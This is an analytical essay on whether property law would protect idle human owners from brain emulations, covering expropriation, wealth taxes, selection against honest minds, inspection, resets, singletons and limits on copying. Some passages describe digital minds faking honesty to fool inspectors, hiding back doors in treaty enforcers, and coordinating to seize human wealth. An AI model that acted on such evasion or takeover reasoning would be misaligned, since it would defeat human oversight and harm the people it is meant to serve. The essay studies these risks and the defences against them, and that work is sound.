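Property law has often excluded a whole class of people without making everyone else's property less secure. Under coverture, a rule of English common law, a woman who married lost her money and other movable goods to her husband, who also took control of her land. Parliament did not let wives keep their own earnings until 1870, or own property separately from their husbands until 1882. By then Britain was the world's leading financial centre, and coverture had given bankers no reason to move their money abroad, because they were men and the rule could not be used to take their property.

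The slave states of the American South also combined secure property for some with none for others. Enslaved people had no legal right to own anything, and courts enforced contracts in which their owners sold or mortgaged them. The loss of rights did spread a little, because kidnappers captured free Black people and sold them as slaves. If humans lost their property, ems who resembled them in some way, perhaps because they had retired or ran slowly, might have a similar reason to worry about losing their own. But most working ems might have no such reason, just as most planters had none.

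These cases don't quite refute Assadi. Coverture and slavery were old, settled rules, so other owners learned nothing new from their enforcement in any one year about whether the courts would honor existing property rights. Robbing people whose property the law had always protected would alarm other owners more.

Assadi writes that President Jefferson encouraged the Cherokees in Georgia to take up modern farming so that they would need less land, and they did. President Jackson's government then took their remaining land, despite its treaties with them, and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was wrong and also hurt the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars against them got worse.

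This example partly undermines his case. The Cherokees' loss frightened other tribes, who were next in line, but white Americans still trusted American courts. White settlers had been moving onto Cherokee land all along. Similarly, if ems robbed humans, other humans would learn never to trust ems, but ems might go on trusting each other.

Confiscating one group's property can also hurt outsiders who do business with that group. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein quote a history of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of rich merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. When the Inquisition jailed a merchant, his creditors couldn't recover their money, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

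Human owners might be safer if ems had claims on their property. If an em bank lends a retiree money against her house, anyone who takes the house may also be taking from the bank. But ems who took the house could repay the bank and keep the rest of its value. And in Hanson's scenario, humans do much of the lending, to ems who start life in debt for their hardware, so many ems would be better off if their creditors disappeared.

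Assadi also notes that conquerors have rarely taken everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. He told AXRP that the Spanish let the Aztec royals join because it made Mexico easier to run, but idle human owners could not help ems in this way. His clearest case of total expropriation is Tasmania, where the British and the Tasmanians shared no law and the Tasmanians had no government the British could negotiate with. Ems would at least start out inside the human legal system, since the first ones would be copies of people who already had bank accounts and houses.

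People who expect AI to overtake humans could already act on the fear of being the next victims by not eating animals, to set a good example. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than other people, but that most still eat meat. Assadi replied that animals don't respect anyone's life in return, and that few people have yet thought about AI in this way, though he wondered if he should become vegetarian again. The comparison isn't exact, because animals also can't make contracts, but it suggests that people give little weight to a precedent when the victims are plainly unlike them.

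Humans might be the clearest exception, because no em will ever become a biological human. Shared law would protect humans only if enough powerful ems feared that robbing humans would lead to robbing all idle owners.

### Whether digital minds would act together

Even if ems can tell humans apart from themselves, they may not unite against them. Assadi observes that most ways of dividing the world into two groups never lead to war. He sees no strong reason to expect wars between AIs and humans rather than between mixed groups of both. But he thinks AIs without rights would have a reason to unite, as slaves have in revolts. A lineage that manages the savings of a million retirees would also lose its business if another lineage took those savings, so it might fight on the retirees' side.

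Minds that coordinated perfectly would have less need for property law among themselves, and might drop it for everyone. Assadi doubts that digital minds could coordinate this well. Even fully rational parties fail to reach agreement when they can't prove what they know or can't commit to keeping a promise. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one side could hide a back door in it. Copies of one em would have fewer such problems with each other than with rival lineages, so property law might matter more between lineages than within one.

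Minds that coordinate better than humans, though not perfectly, might still leave human property alone. Amazon has legal and management systems that a man selling ice cream on the beach will probably never understand, yet it doesn't take his cart. Assadi thinks the seller is safe because he and Amazon both developed under the same system of property. The comparison is less reassuring because Amazon doesn't control the police and courts that protect the seller, whereas in an em economy the police and judges would be ems.

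Assadi accepts that property rights can't protect anyone from a single AI that overtakes everyone else so quickly that it needs nobody. Whether this can happen depends partly on how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time researchers double their cumulative effort. If the number is above one, progress could keep accelerating on its own. Assadi thinks available estimates make the number about equally likely to be above or below one. But he puts the chance of such runaway progress at only 5 to 10 per cent, because computing power would stay fixed while it lasted and AIs would have to produce all their own data.

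Filan worried that, among many independent AIs, one reckless attack could start a chain reaction. He suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of attempting expropriation. If 139 AIs each had that chance independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one would try. Once one AI has broken the rule, others have less reason to keep it. Assadi shared this concern, but said that AIs might police each other to protect the system. They would have to do so reliably, because most of the damage to the system would come from the first theft that went unpunished.

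When asked, Assadi put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He also expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them. So even if he is right, an idle owner who survives can't be sure of keeping what she has.

### Losing property without any theft

Humans could also become poor even if ems obeyed every law. A reader of the LessWrong post *AI rights for human safety* asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply discussed what humans might still be able to sell, but this doesn't help people who sell nothing. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property whatever humans do, because they will earn more and invest their earnings. That wouldn't necessarily make humans poorer, but it would leave them with less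 influence over the law.

Ems could tax human wealth if they had votes or controlled the government. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and non-citizens in the United States have secure contracts even though they can't vote in federal elections, and that few governments tax such groups so heavily that their rights become worthless. A government that did so would lose the benefits of doing business with them. A human owner who doesn't work has less to withhold, and ems can manage without her capital if patient em lineages save enough to fund every worthwhile project.

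Suppose a retiree has $1 million, earns 5 per cent on it and spends $40,000 a year. If the government introduces a 5 per cent tax on wealth, the tax takes everything she earns, so she has to spend her capital, which is gone after 25 years. No court has questioned her ownership of anything. Rich ems would resist the tax if it applied to them too, and their resistance may be her best protection. If it applied only to biological humans, it would be another narrow exception like coverture.

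The threat of war can also transfer property without a war. In an example that Salib and Goldstein borrow, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects to end up with 40 per cent. Each side then prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than 40 per cent. If ems instead have a 99 per cent chance of winning, they expect 79.2 per cent from a war and humans expect 0.8 per cent. Ems would then rather fight than let humans keep half of everything. If humans hand over 30 of their 50 per cent, both sides do better than they would expect to from a war, so peace holds, but humans lose three-fifths of their wealth.

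Assadi similarly describes Jefferson's policy as a semi-coerced sale, in which tribes would exchange most of their land for ploughs and training and keep a secure title to the rest. He considers this economically rational but doesn't claim that it was just. Such a sale leaves the law of property largely intact, because both parties have signed a contract.

Ordinary bargains carry risks too. While a retiree sleeps on an offer for eight hours, an em lawyer who runs a thousand times faster has the equivalent of eleven months to improve it. If she loses 1 per cent of her wealth each week to lawful overcharging, after a year she has 59 per cent as much as a better-advised neighbour with the same investments, and after ten years about half of 1 per cent. In an economy that doubles every month, she could still be much richer than when she started. She could also hire her own em lawyer, if she can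 tell which ones are honest.

Clara's rule wouldn't prevent any of these lawful losses, except perhaps the forced sale, because taxing someone or driving a hard bargain isn't stealing. An em who cared about retirees for their own sake might vote against the tax or warn them about the contract. Leaving human property alone may survive competition more easily than caring about humans does, but it protects humans less once others learn to take their money lawfully.

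### Thieves who don't get caught

Shared law makes honesty profitable only where the police catch enough thieves. Punishment also changes which thieves are left. Suppose half of thieving lineages are careless and the police catch them in 20 per cent of their thefts, while the other half are careful and the police catch them in only 2 per cent. As before, a thief gains a tenth of a year's income if he escapes and loses a full year's if he is caught. One theft a year then costs careless lineages 12 per cent of their income on average and earns careful ones 7.8 per cent.

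At first the police catch 11 per cent of thefts, which is enough to make theft unprofitable on average. If each lineage grows or shrinks by as much as theft raises or lowers its income, after ten years 88 per cent of the thieves are careful and the police catch only about 4 per cent of thefts. Theft now pays on average, even though no thief has become better at it and the police haven't become worse. The police would need to improve just to keep honesty as profitable as it was before.

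Selection can also weaken the punishment of shirkers. An em who convincingly pretends to punish thieves avoids both the burden of punishing them and the penalty for shirking. She might report a thief too late or, as a juror, find a friend's lineage innocent. Ems would watch each other most closely when the victim was another em, because they would suffer directly if such thefts spread. They might check much less carefully how well their neighbours investigated the robbery of a human retiree. Protection for humans could therefore fade while the courts continued to work well for ems.

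### When the two motives come apart

Clara leaves retirees' savings alone because she thinks stealing is wrong. Another em, Tess, leaves them alone only because she expects the courts to punish her. As long as Tess is right about the courts, both ems behave the same way, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them work. They also earn the same income and make equally many copies, so Clara's scruple doesn't put her at a competitive disadvantage.

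They act differently when Tess expects to gain by theft, whatever the reason:

| Situation | Clara | Tess | Which lineage gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The courts catch most thieves | Leaves the money | Leaves the money | Neither |
| A theft is very unlikely to come to light | Leaves the money | Takes it | Tess's |
| Ems vote to confiscate human property | Refuses her share | Takes her share | Tess's, once |
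| Her lineage can't pay next month's rent | Leaves the money and stops running | Steals the rent | Tess's, if she gets away with it |
| Her allies become too strong for the courts | Leaves the money | Takes it | Tess's |
| Most ems punish those who won't rob humans | Refuses and pays the penalty | Joins in | Tess's |
| A theft looks safe but isn't | Leaves the money | Takes it and loses more | Clara's |

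The last row shows that a scruple can be an advantage. Suppose safe thefts raise Tess's income by 1 per cent a year, but once every fifty years she misjudges the risk and loses half a year's income. The gains and losses cancel out, and Clara keeps pace without working out which thefts are safe. If Tess is overconfident, Clara pulls ahead. Selection would then favour minds that refuse to steal on principle over those that steal whenever they think it is safe, though minds that judge the risk accurately would do better than either.

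If safe opportunities are rare, selection separates the two motives very slowly. Suppose one generation in a hundred offers a safe theft that would raise a lineage's growth by 1 per cent for that generation. The scruple then lowers growth by an average of about 0.01 per cent per generation. By the formula for the odds, ems like Clara would take about 46,000 generations to fall from 99 to 50 per cent of the population, or 126 years if a generation lasts a day.

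But shared law does little to preserve the scruple either. If the scruple doesn't affect an em's income, selection won't replace the ems who lose it through enhancement, persuasion or drift. If one em in a thousand like Clara became an em like Tess each generation, and none changed back, half would have changed after about 693 generations, which is less than two years at one generation a day. Retirees' savings might be safe throughout that time, but if the courts then stopped protecting human owners, half of the ems who had once refused on principle to rob them would be willing to do it.

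## Changing what selection rewards

A society that wants ems like Clara to stay common could pay them for the trait that puts them at a disadvantage. Bostrom sees only two ways to stop competition from removing such a trait. One is to prevent minds without it from ever arising, which he doubts anyone could do. The other is to change how much the trait helps or hinders a mind in being copied, which he calls modifying the fitness function. Laws, taxes and other people's attitudes already affect this, so every society partly decides which traits are fit. Bostrom thinks societies may have to start doing so on purpose.

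He would restrain minds that lack the trait only if they threaten to shrink the resources of the minds he wants to protect. Many minds without it would be harmless or useful, as many other species are to humans.

### Taxes and subsidies

Bostrom wants to protect what he calls "eudaemonic" minds, which are conscious and enjoy things like humour and friendship for their own sake. A ban on outsourcing would shield them from competition with uploads who buy in their thinking, but it would be expensive, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to do a job. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Firms would then outsource only where it brings the greatest returns, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic minds to thrive.

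We can work out the size of the subsidy from the selection cost, s. Suppose a scruple about retirees' savings costs its holders 1 per cent of their growth, and growth is proportional to income. A subsidy of s ÷ (1 − s), or 1.01 per cent of income, lets them keep pace with everyone else. If the government raises the money by taxing ems who lack the scruple, the tax slows those ems down, so a smaller subsidy is enough. Let p be the share of ems who have the scruple, and suppose all ems earn the same. Both groups then grow equally fast when

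subsidy = s(1 − p) ÷ (1 − s(1 − p))

tax = sp ÷ (1 − s(1 − p))

| Share of ems with the scruple | Subsidy to each of them | Tax on each of the others | Generations until a rival power with 1% of all resources has half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00% of income | 0.01% of income | 45,500 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 912 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.99% | 462 |

The government never has to move more than about a quarter of 1 per cent of all income from one group to the other. With the subsidy, Ruth also no longer wants to delete her scruple, because doing so would not help her lineage grow.

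Ems near subsistence have almost nothing to pay a tax with, so others bear the cost. Suppose the number of computers is fixed and ems spend their whole $100 wage on rent. If nearly all of them have a scruple that costs $1, and the tax takes about as much from the rest, no em can bid more than about $99 for a computer. Computer owners lose the other dollar, and in Hanson's scenario many of them are the retirees whom the scruple protects. If factories can instead build computers at a constant price, the rent stays the same. Fewer ems can then afford to run, so wages rise and employers bear the cost.

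Ems could escape the tax by faking the scruple. If an em who lacks it has a chance f of collecting the subsidy, and the money comes from outside the em population, the subsidy has to rise to s ÷ (1 − s − f). With s at 1 per cent, the subsidy has to be about 2 per cent of income if half the fakers succeed and 11 per cent if nine in ten do. If 99 per cent succeed, no subsidy is large enough. Tess, who is honest only because she fears the courts, would pass any test based on her record. To tell her from Clara, inspectors would have to read her mind or offer her a chance to steal that looked safe.

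Perhaps governments don't need to do any of this, because people who value eudaemonic minds can pay to sustain them themselves, just as people today balance spending against investment without needing a tax on investment. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that this would be enough. One is that values change, so the people who now want to pay may stop wanting to.

Another problem is free riding. Suppose $1 million would sustain a eudaemonic community forever, and two million people would each give $1 to guarantee that. Each knows that a single dollar makes almost no difference, so they all spend their dollar on something else and the community disappears. They would all have preferred a rule that made everyone pay.

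Bostrom's remaining reason is that property rights may not hold. Powerful minds could rob eudaemonic ones in a coup or in many small raids, or persuade governments to pass laws favouring the powerful. Eudaemonic minds could steal too, but he expects them to lose more to theft than they would gain from it, because they are less productive. Even perfect enforcement of property rights would leave unclaimed space to the fastest-growing minds.

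That last reason makes a subsidy for respecting property look slightly odd. A government strong enough to tax would-be robbers could probably also catch most of them, and then honesty would be only a small disadvantage. The subsidy is most useful where courts miss thefts, but those are also the cases where it is hardest to tell who deserves the money.

### Rival powers and the singleton

The subsidy spreads the burden of the scruple across the population, but the society still bears it, so the competition moves from lineages to countries. If 99 per cent of a country's ems have the scruple, its economy grows about 1 per cent less per generation than that of a country whose ems all lack it. If the scrupulous country starts with 99 per cent of the world's resources, the other country catches up after 462 generations (last column of the table). Without the subsidy, ems lacking the scruple would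 have become half the population after 457 generations, so the subsidy hardly slows the competition.

Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can put other goals above growth without losing to a competitor. It also has to prevent challenges from within, perhaps by taxing different kinds of mind differently and banning the most dangerous kinds.

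The claim is less radical than it sounds, because Bostrom counts many arrangements as singletons, including a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a stable alliance of leading powers. Even a widely shared moral code would count if it provided for its own enforcement. In all of these, no group can leave and outgrow the rest.

A country could also keep a costly policy without a singleton if it had some offsetting advantage. If ems in the scrupulous country trust each other enough to save 1 per cent of their income by needing fewer locks and lawyers, they don't fall behind. A country that does fall behind could still survive if it can defend its borders, although it would have less and less influence outside them.

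Bostrom considers whether a general war might leave eudaemonic minds secure even if no one planned that outcome. He doubts that such a war would have just two sides. Alliances would probably mix eudaemonic minds with others, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they had joined permanently by letting their allies scan them. Some eudaemonic minds could then offer their support to the eventual winners in return for permanent protection. But a victorious alliance that can never break up is a kind of singleton, and Bostrom would rather build a singleton directly than arrive at one through a war that wastes resources and might kill everyone.

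Distance is a further problem, since a law made on Earth takes years to reach another star. Bostrom suggests building into every coloniser a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law requiring it to give all its offspring the same desire. Checks on new minds would become stricter as technology improved. If the chance of disobedience started at 0.1 per cent and halved with each generation, a line of colonisers would have less than a 0.2 per cent chance of ever breaking away. If it stayed at 0.1 per cent, half of all such lines would have broken away after 693 generations.

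Bostrom admits that creating a singleton might raise the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. If one country is about to confiscate idle owners' savings, they may be able to move some of the money to another country first, but under a singleton they would have nowhere to move it.

### Paying younger minds to stay loyal

Human owners could also pay for respect themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that people might aim for AI systems with provably benign values, which would build only successors with such values. Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, replied that worries about AI are part of an ordinary conflict between generations, in which older people have always wanted younger ones to treat them well and stay loyal to their customs. In his blog post *Chalmers Reply #2*, he recommended strong enforcement of retirement and bequest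 contracts, so that older generations could save for their later years and "cheaply pay younger generations to preserve old loyalties".

A retiree might set up a trust that pays a lineage each year it passes a test of whether it would leave human savings alone. Courts would enforce the trust, and Hanson hopes ems would hesitate to break such contracts because so much else depends on contract law. He concedes that courts today enforce few such conditions in wills, because people dislike being ruled by the dead.

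Idle human owners could compensate ems for respecting their property, but they might eventually run out of money. Suppose humans and ems each start with $100 trillion, the economy doubles every month, and respecting human property costs the ems 1 per cent of what they would otherwise gain. After a month, the humans have $200 trillion and pay the ems $1 trillion, which brings the ems to $200 trillion. A month later, the humans have $398 trillion and pay $2 trillion. Human wealth falls by half a percentage point relative to the ems' wealth each month, so the humans run out of money after 200 months, or nearly 17 years.

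| Humans' share of all wealth at the start | How long they can pay |
|---|---|
| 90% | 150 years |
| 50% | 16.7 years |
| 10% | 22 months |

These figures leave out the owners' living expenses, which soon become trivial compared with such growth. They also assume that the ems' loss is 1 per cent of the growth in their wealth. If it were 1 per cent of their wages, and wages were five times as large as that growth, owners who started with half of everything could keep paying for only 40 months.

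But the economy can't double 200 times. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, an article on Hanson's scenario, the em economy would be thousands to perhaps billions of times larger than the human economy within two years. If growth stopped then, humans who started with half of all wealth would still have 88 per cent as much as the ems. They could pay the ems 1 per cent of the ems' income indefinitely, using about 1.1 per cent of their own. Loyalty therefore looks affordable if humans start out rich and it costs only 1 per cent of the ems' income.

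However, every payment comes out of the property that the ems could seize. If ems acted together, they could take the whole fortune today, which is worth at least as much as any series of payments from it. A loyalty contract can deter a lone thief, whose lineage would lose its yearly payment if he were caught. The contract alone can't deter ems from seizing the property together, so owners would still need them to fear that a seizure might fail or that they might be robbed next.

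The contract's definition of loyalty also affects what the owners get. Tess would sign a contract that pays for good behaviour, but she would stop behaving well as soon as theft paid better. A more demanding contract might pay her to edit herself to be like Clara and to let inspectors confirm the result. The edited Tess would keep respecting human savings even if the payments stopped, although her lineage would then start to shrink relative to others.

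Contracts also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it rusts metal and feeds fires. The AIs would subsidise oxygen for everyone already alive who needed it and charge newcomers the market price. The commenter asked on what basis 10 billion humans could object. He also mentioned that hyperinflation could wipe out all inherited wealth, and ems could cause it without breaking any contracts.

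Hanson thinks his approach is far easier and safer than the controls needed even to attempt Chalmers' proof. He is probably right that it is easier, since people have drawn up wills and pensions for centuries. But Chalmers' minds would have the advantage of leaving retirees alone even after the retirees had run out of money.

### Copies that start afresh

A lineage might avoid losing its values by never running any copy for long. Shulman's superorganisms, whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group, could do this. The group would save an em when she is rested, trained and thoroughly tested, then repeatedly delete working copies and start new ones from that file, as the employer of Alexander's surgeon did.

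Restarting a lineage of ems from the same saved file every evening makes drift almost harmless. If one em in a thousand loses a scruple each day, half of all ems will have lost it after 693 days without resets. With resets, only about one copy in a thousand will have lost it by the end of any day, no matter how many years pass. Saving the files wouldn't cost much, since Hanson estimates that ems could afford to store a copy of themselves every five minutes of subjective time.

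Unlike a subsidy, resetting might pay for itself, because every copy starts work at her best. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. If deletion is bad for the copies, they bear the burden. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought she dies. An em who thinks she survives might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Another might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for her country.

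But resetting does nothing about competition between lineages. If two superorganisms reset equally often and the honest one earns 1 per cent less, it still shrinks relative to the other by 1 per cent per generation. Human owners would benefit only if something else kept the honest one in business, such as a government that hired it as a police force.

Shulman thinks governments might copy one trusted brain emulation billions of times to staff the army, the civil service and the police, with perhaps one copy to watch each resident. Such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or enforce limits on copying. But a copy for every resident would take up half the computers, and a country with so many police would have trouble keeping up with a rival that had few.

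Constant inspection need not destroy privacy. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that an inspector could search a private computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. If the inspector's source code were public, the computer's owner could check that the inspector worked as promised.

The same method could help rival powers trust each other. In Shulman's proposal, teams with copies from every member lineage inspect all the signatories for violations. The teams can send only short public messages, so they can't smuggle out secrets in code, and each member can raise the alarm independently. Regular resets erase whatever else they have learned. A country could then admit inspectors from its enemies without revealing its defences, and enough such treaties might together create a singleton.

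Two powers could also build a single mind to enforce their treaty. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less sophisticated side design the enforcer and the other side inspect it, so that the more sophisticated side would find it hard to hide a back door. This works only if the less sophisticated side can design a capable enough enforcer. They think human security will require extraordinarily stable institutions of some kind, because wars and expropriations may happen on digital timescales. At a thousand times human speed, a once-a-century event would happen about every five weeks.

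### Saved mistakes and Hanson's objections

A saved file preserves bad values as faithfully as good ones. If the tested em respects her employer's property but not a retiree's, every copy will do the same for as long as the lineage uses the file. Shulman warns that a police force of such copies could create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He also describes a war in which one side can destroy the other but would lose 90 per cent of its own people to retaliation. Ordinary citizens would consider that a disaster, but a superorganism might attack because it could use the spoils to build new hardware and replace the dead with copies. For the same reason, a court that deleted a single thief wouldn't deter a superorganism from robbing retirees.

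Some uses of saved copies give the copies less power. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind approve or veto later changes, much as the overseer in a safety pact does. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an AI whose goal is to enforce a constitution, with copies of the original stored in several places so that people can reload it to check its successors. Both ideas depend on choosing the right original. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially any that would remove the wish to reverse them.

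Hanson doubts that superorganisms would become as large or as common as Shulman expects. In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that shared values hold small groups together better than large ones. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and the members of a firm more closely than those of a nation. He takes this as evidence that matching values is hard on a large scale. A mind's values may not be stored in a small, separate file that engineers can copy from one mind to another. The values of a large system's parts may also diverge as the parts adapt to different circumstances. Somebody then has to find and correct the differences, and even minds with identical values can coordinate badly.

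Resetting also throws away what the copies have learned. Suppose one copy spends a year on tax law and another spends it on medicine. There may be no way to merge their skills into one mind, and an em who is fairly good at both may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson therefore expects less innovation from a lineage that keeps returning to one central em. He also thinks evolution and culture have already made people about as loyal to small teams as is useful, so that more loyalty might make them less mentally agile.

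Shulman's method allows for some learning, because a lineage can save a new file after a copy has mastered something. But the values can then drift with each new file. Suppose a copy studies for 30 days every year before the lineage saves her, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of losing her scruple. She has about a 3 per cent chance of losing it each year. If tests catch nine in ten such losses, the chance that the lineage saves a dishonest copy is about 0.3 per cent a year, or about one in four over a century. Every copy made from that file would then be dishonest, whereas ordinary drift would have changed only some of them.

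Hanson's other main objection is that contracts achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. Before an em starts to run, she could agree to begin with certain resources and to end when she can no longer pay for her upkeep. Farmers have long lived on roughly those terms, since they starved if their land didn't produce enough. Ems would need property law anyway to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying it among copies of the same em would add little expense. Hanson grants that copies of one intensely trained worker would find it easier to agree, but he sees no reason to expect much more large-scale coordination as a result.

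This seems a good reply to the claim that competition will favour superorganisms, because an employer who can rent fresh copies by contract doesn't need their devotion. It is less helpful to someone who wants values to last. A contract that ends an em's life when her money runs out doesn't affect what she wants until then, and she could lose all her original scruples without breaking it.

### Limits on copying

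All these arrangements would be easier to maintain if ems weren't so poor. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) attributes the escape from Malthusian wages to industrialisation, which made labour the scarce input to production instead of land. Wages then rose along with a twentyfold increase in output. A limit on copying would make em labour scarce too.

Limiting the number of ems would also reduce the value of what humans own. The same paper notes that land was worth far more, relative to other things, when workers were plentiful. Computers and land earn the most rent when a huge number of ems bid for them. Retirees who support a limit would have to accept smaller returns in exchange for ems having less reason to rob them.

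Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such limits needn't discriminate against digital minds. They imagine a machine that lets humans turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely restrict its use, since it would soon bankrupt any welfare system. They might issue permits by quota or require would-be parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If people could clone themselves, elections would also need new rules, and an original might have to share her vote with her copies. Without such a rule, a lineage that wanted human savings could copy itself until it had enough votes to confiscate them.

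A bond would greatly slow copying. Suppose an em's computer rents for $100 a year, her wage is $150, and investments return 5 per cent. A bond of $2,000 pays the rent for ever. An em whose own bond covers her rent can save her whole wage and afford a bond for one copy in about ten and a half years. If generations are that long, a scruple that carries a 1 per cent disadvantage takes 457 generations, or about 4,800 years, to fall from 99 to 50 per cent of the population. Every em would also own some capital, so she could keep a costly value without dying out, and she would have something to lose if property law collapsed.

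A government could go further and allow copying only for lineages that inspectors find honest. Respect for human property would then matter more to a lineage's growth than any talent, because a lineage without it couldn't grow. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar proposal for protecting humans who are hopelessly outnumbered. They suggest creating a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and who design their successors to want the same.

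They think the agreement could require digital minds to give up very little. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans kept 0.01 per cent, humans might be nearly as content as if they had everything, because the world would be so rich. Seizing the humans' share would increase the digital minds' resources by only about one part in 10,000.

Shulman and Bostrom respond to the worry that it is wrong to give minds a loyalty they never chose by arguing that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's to chance. They also hope to add respect for humans with a "light touch", so that it doesn't cause inner conflict or get in the way of the mind's other business. That would also help the respect survive competition, since it would barely reduce how much work the mind could do.

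Any limit on copying greatly rewards whoever evades it. Like Hughes, Bostrom and Shulman accept that enforcement would have to reach even private computers. National rules wouldn't be enough. If a country that allowed unrestricted copying doubled its economy every few weeks, Shulman expects it would gain a decisive economic and military lead. Other countries would then drop their limits, or the leading country might impose its values on them by force.

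Even a small gap in enforcement could matter within months. Suppose countries with 99 per cent of the world's economy limit copying and double their output every year, while a territory with the other 1 per cent allows it freely and doubles its output every month. The territory would overtake the rest of the world in a little over seven months. Ems who can't find such a territory on Earth could look for one in space, which, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, holds nearly all of the solar system's resources. The limits would therefore have to cover launches as well as computers, and the countries that agreed to them would have to be willing to stop the first defector while they were still stronger than it.
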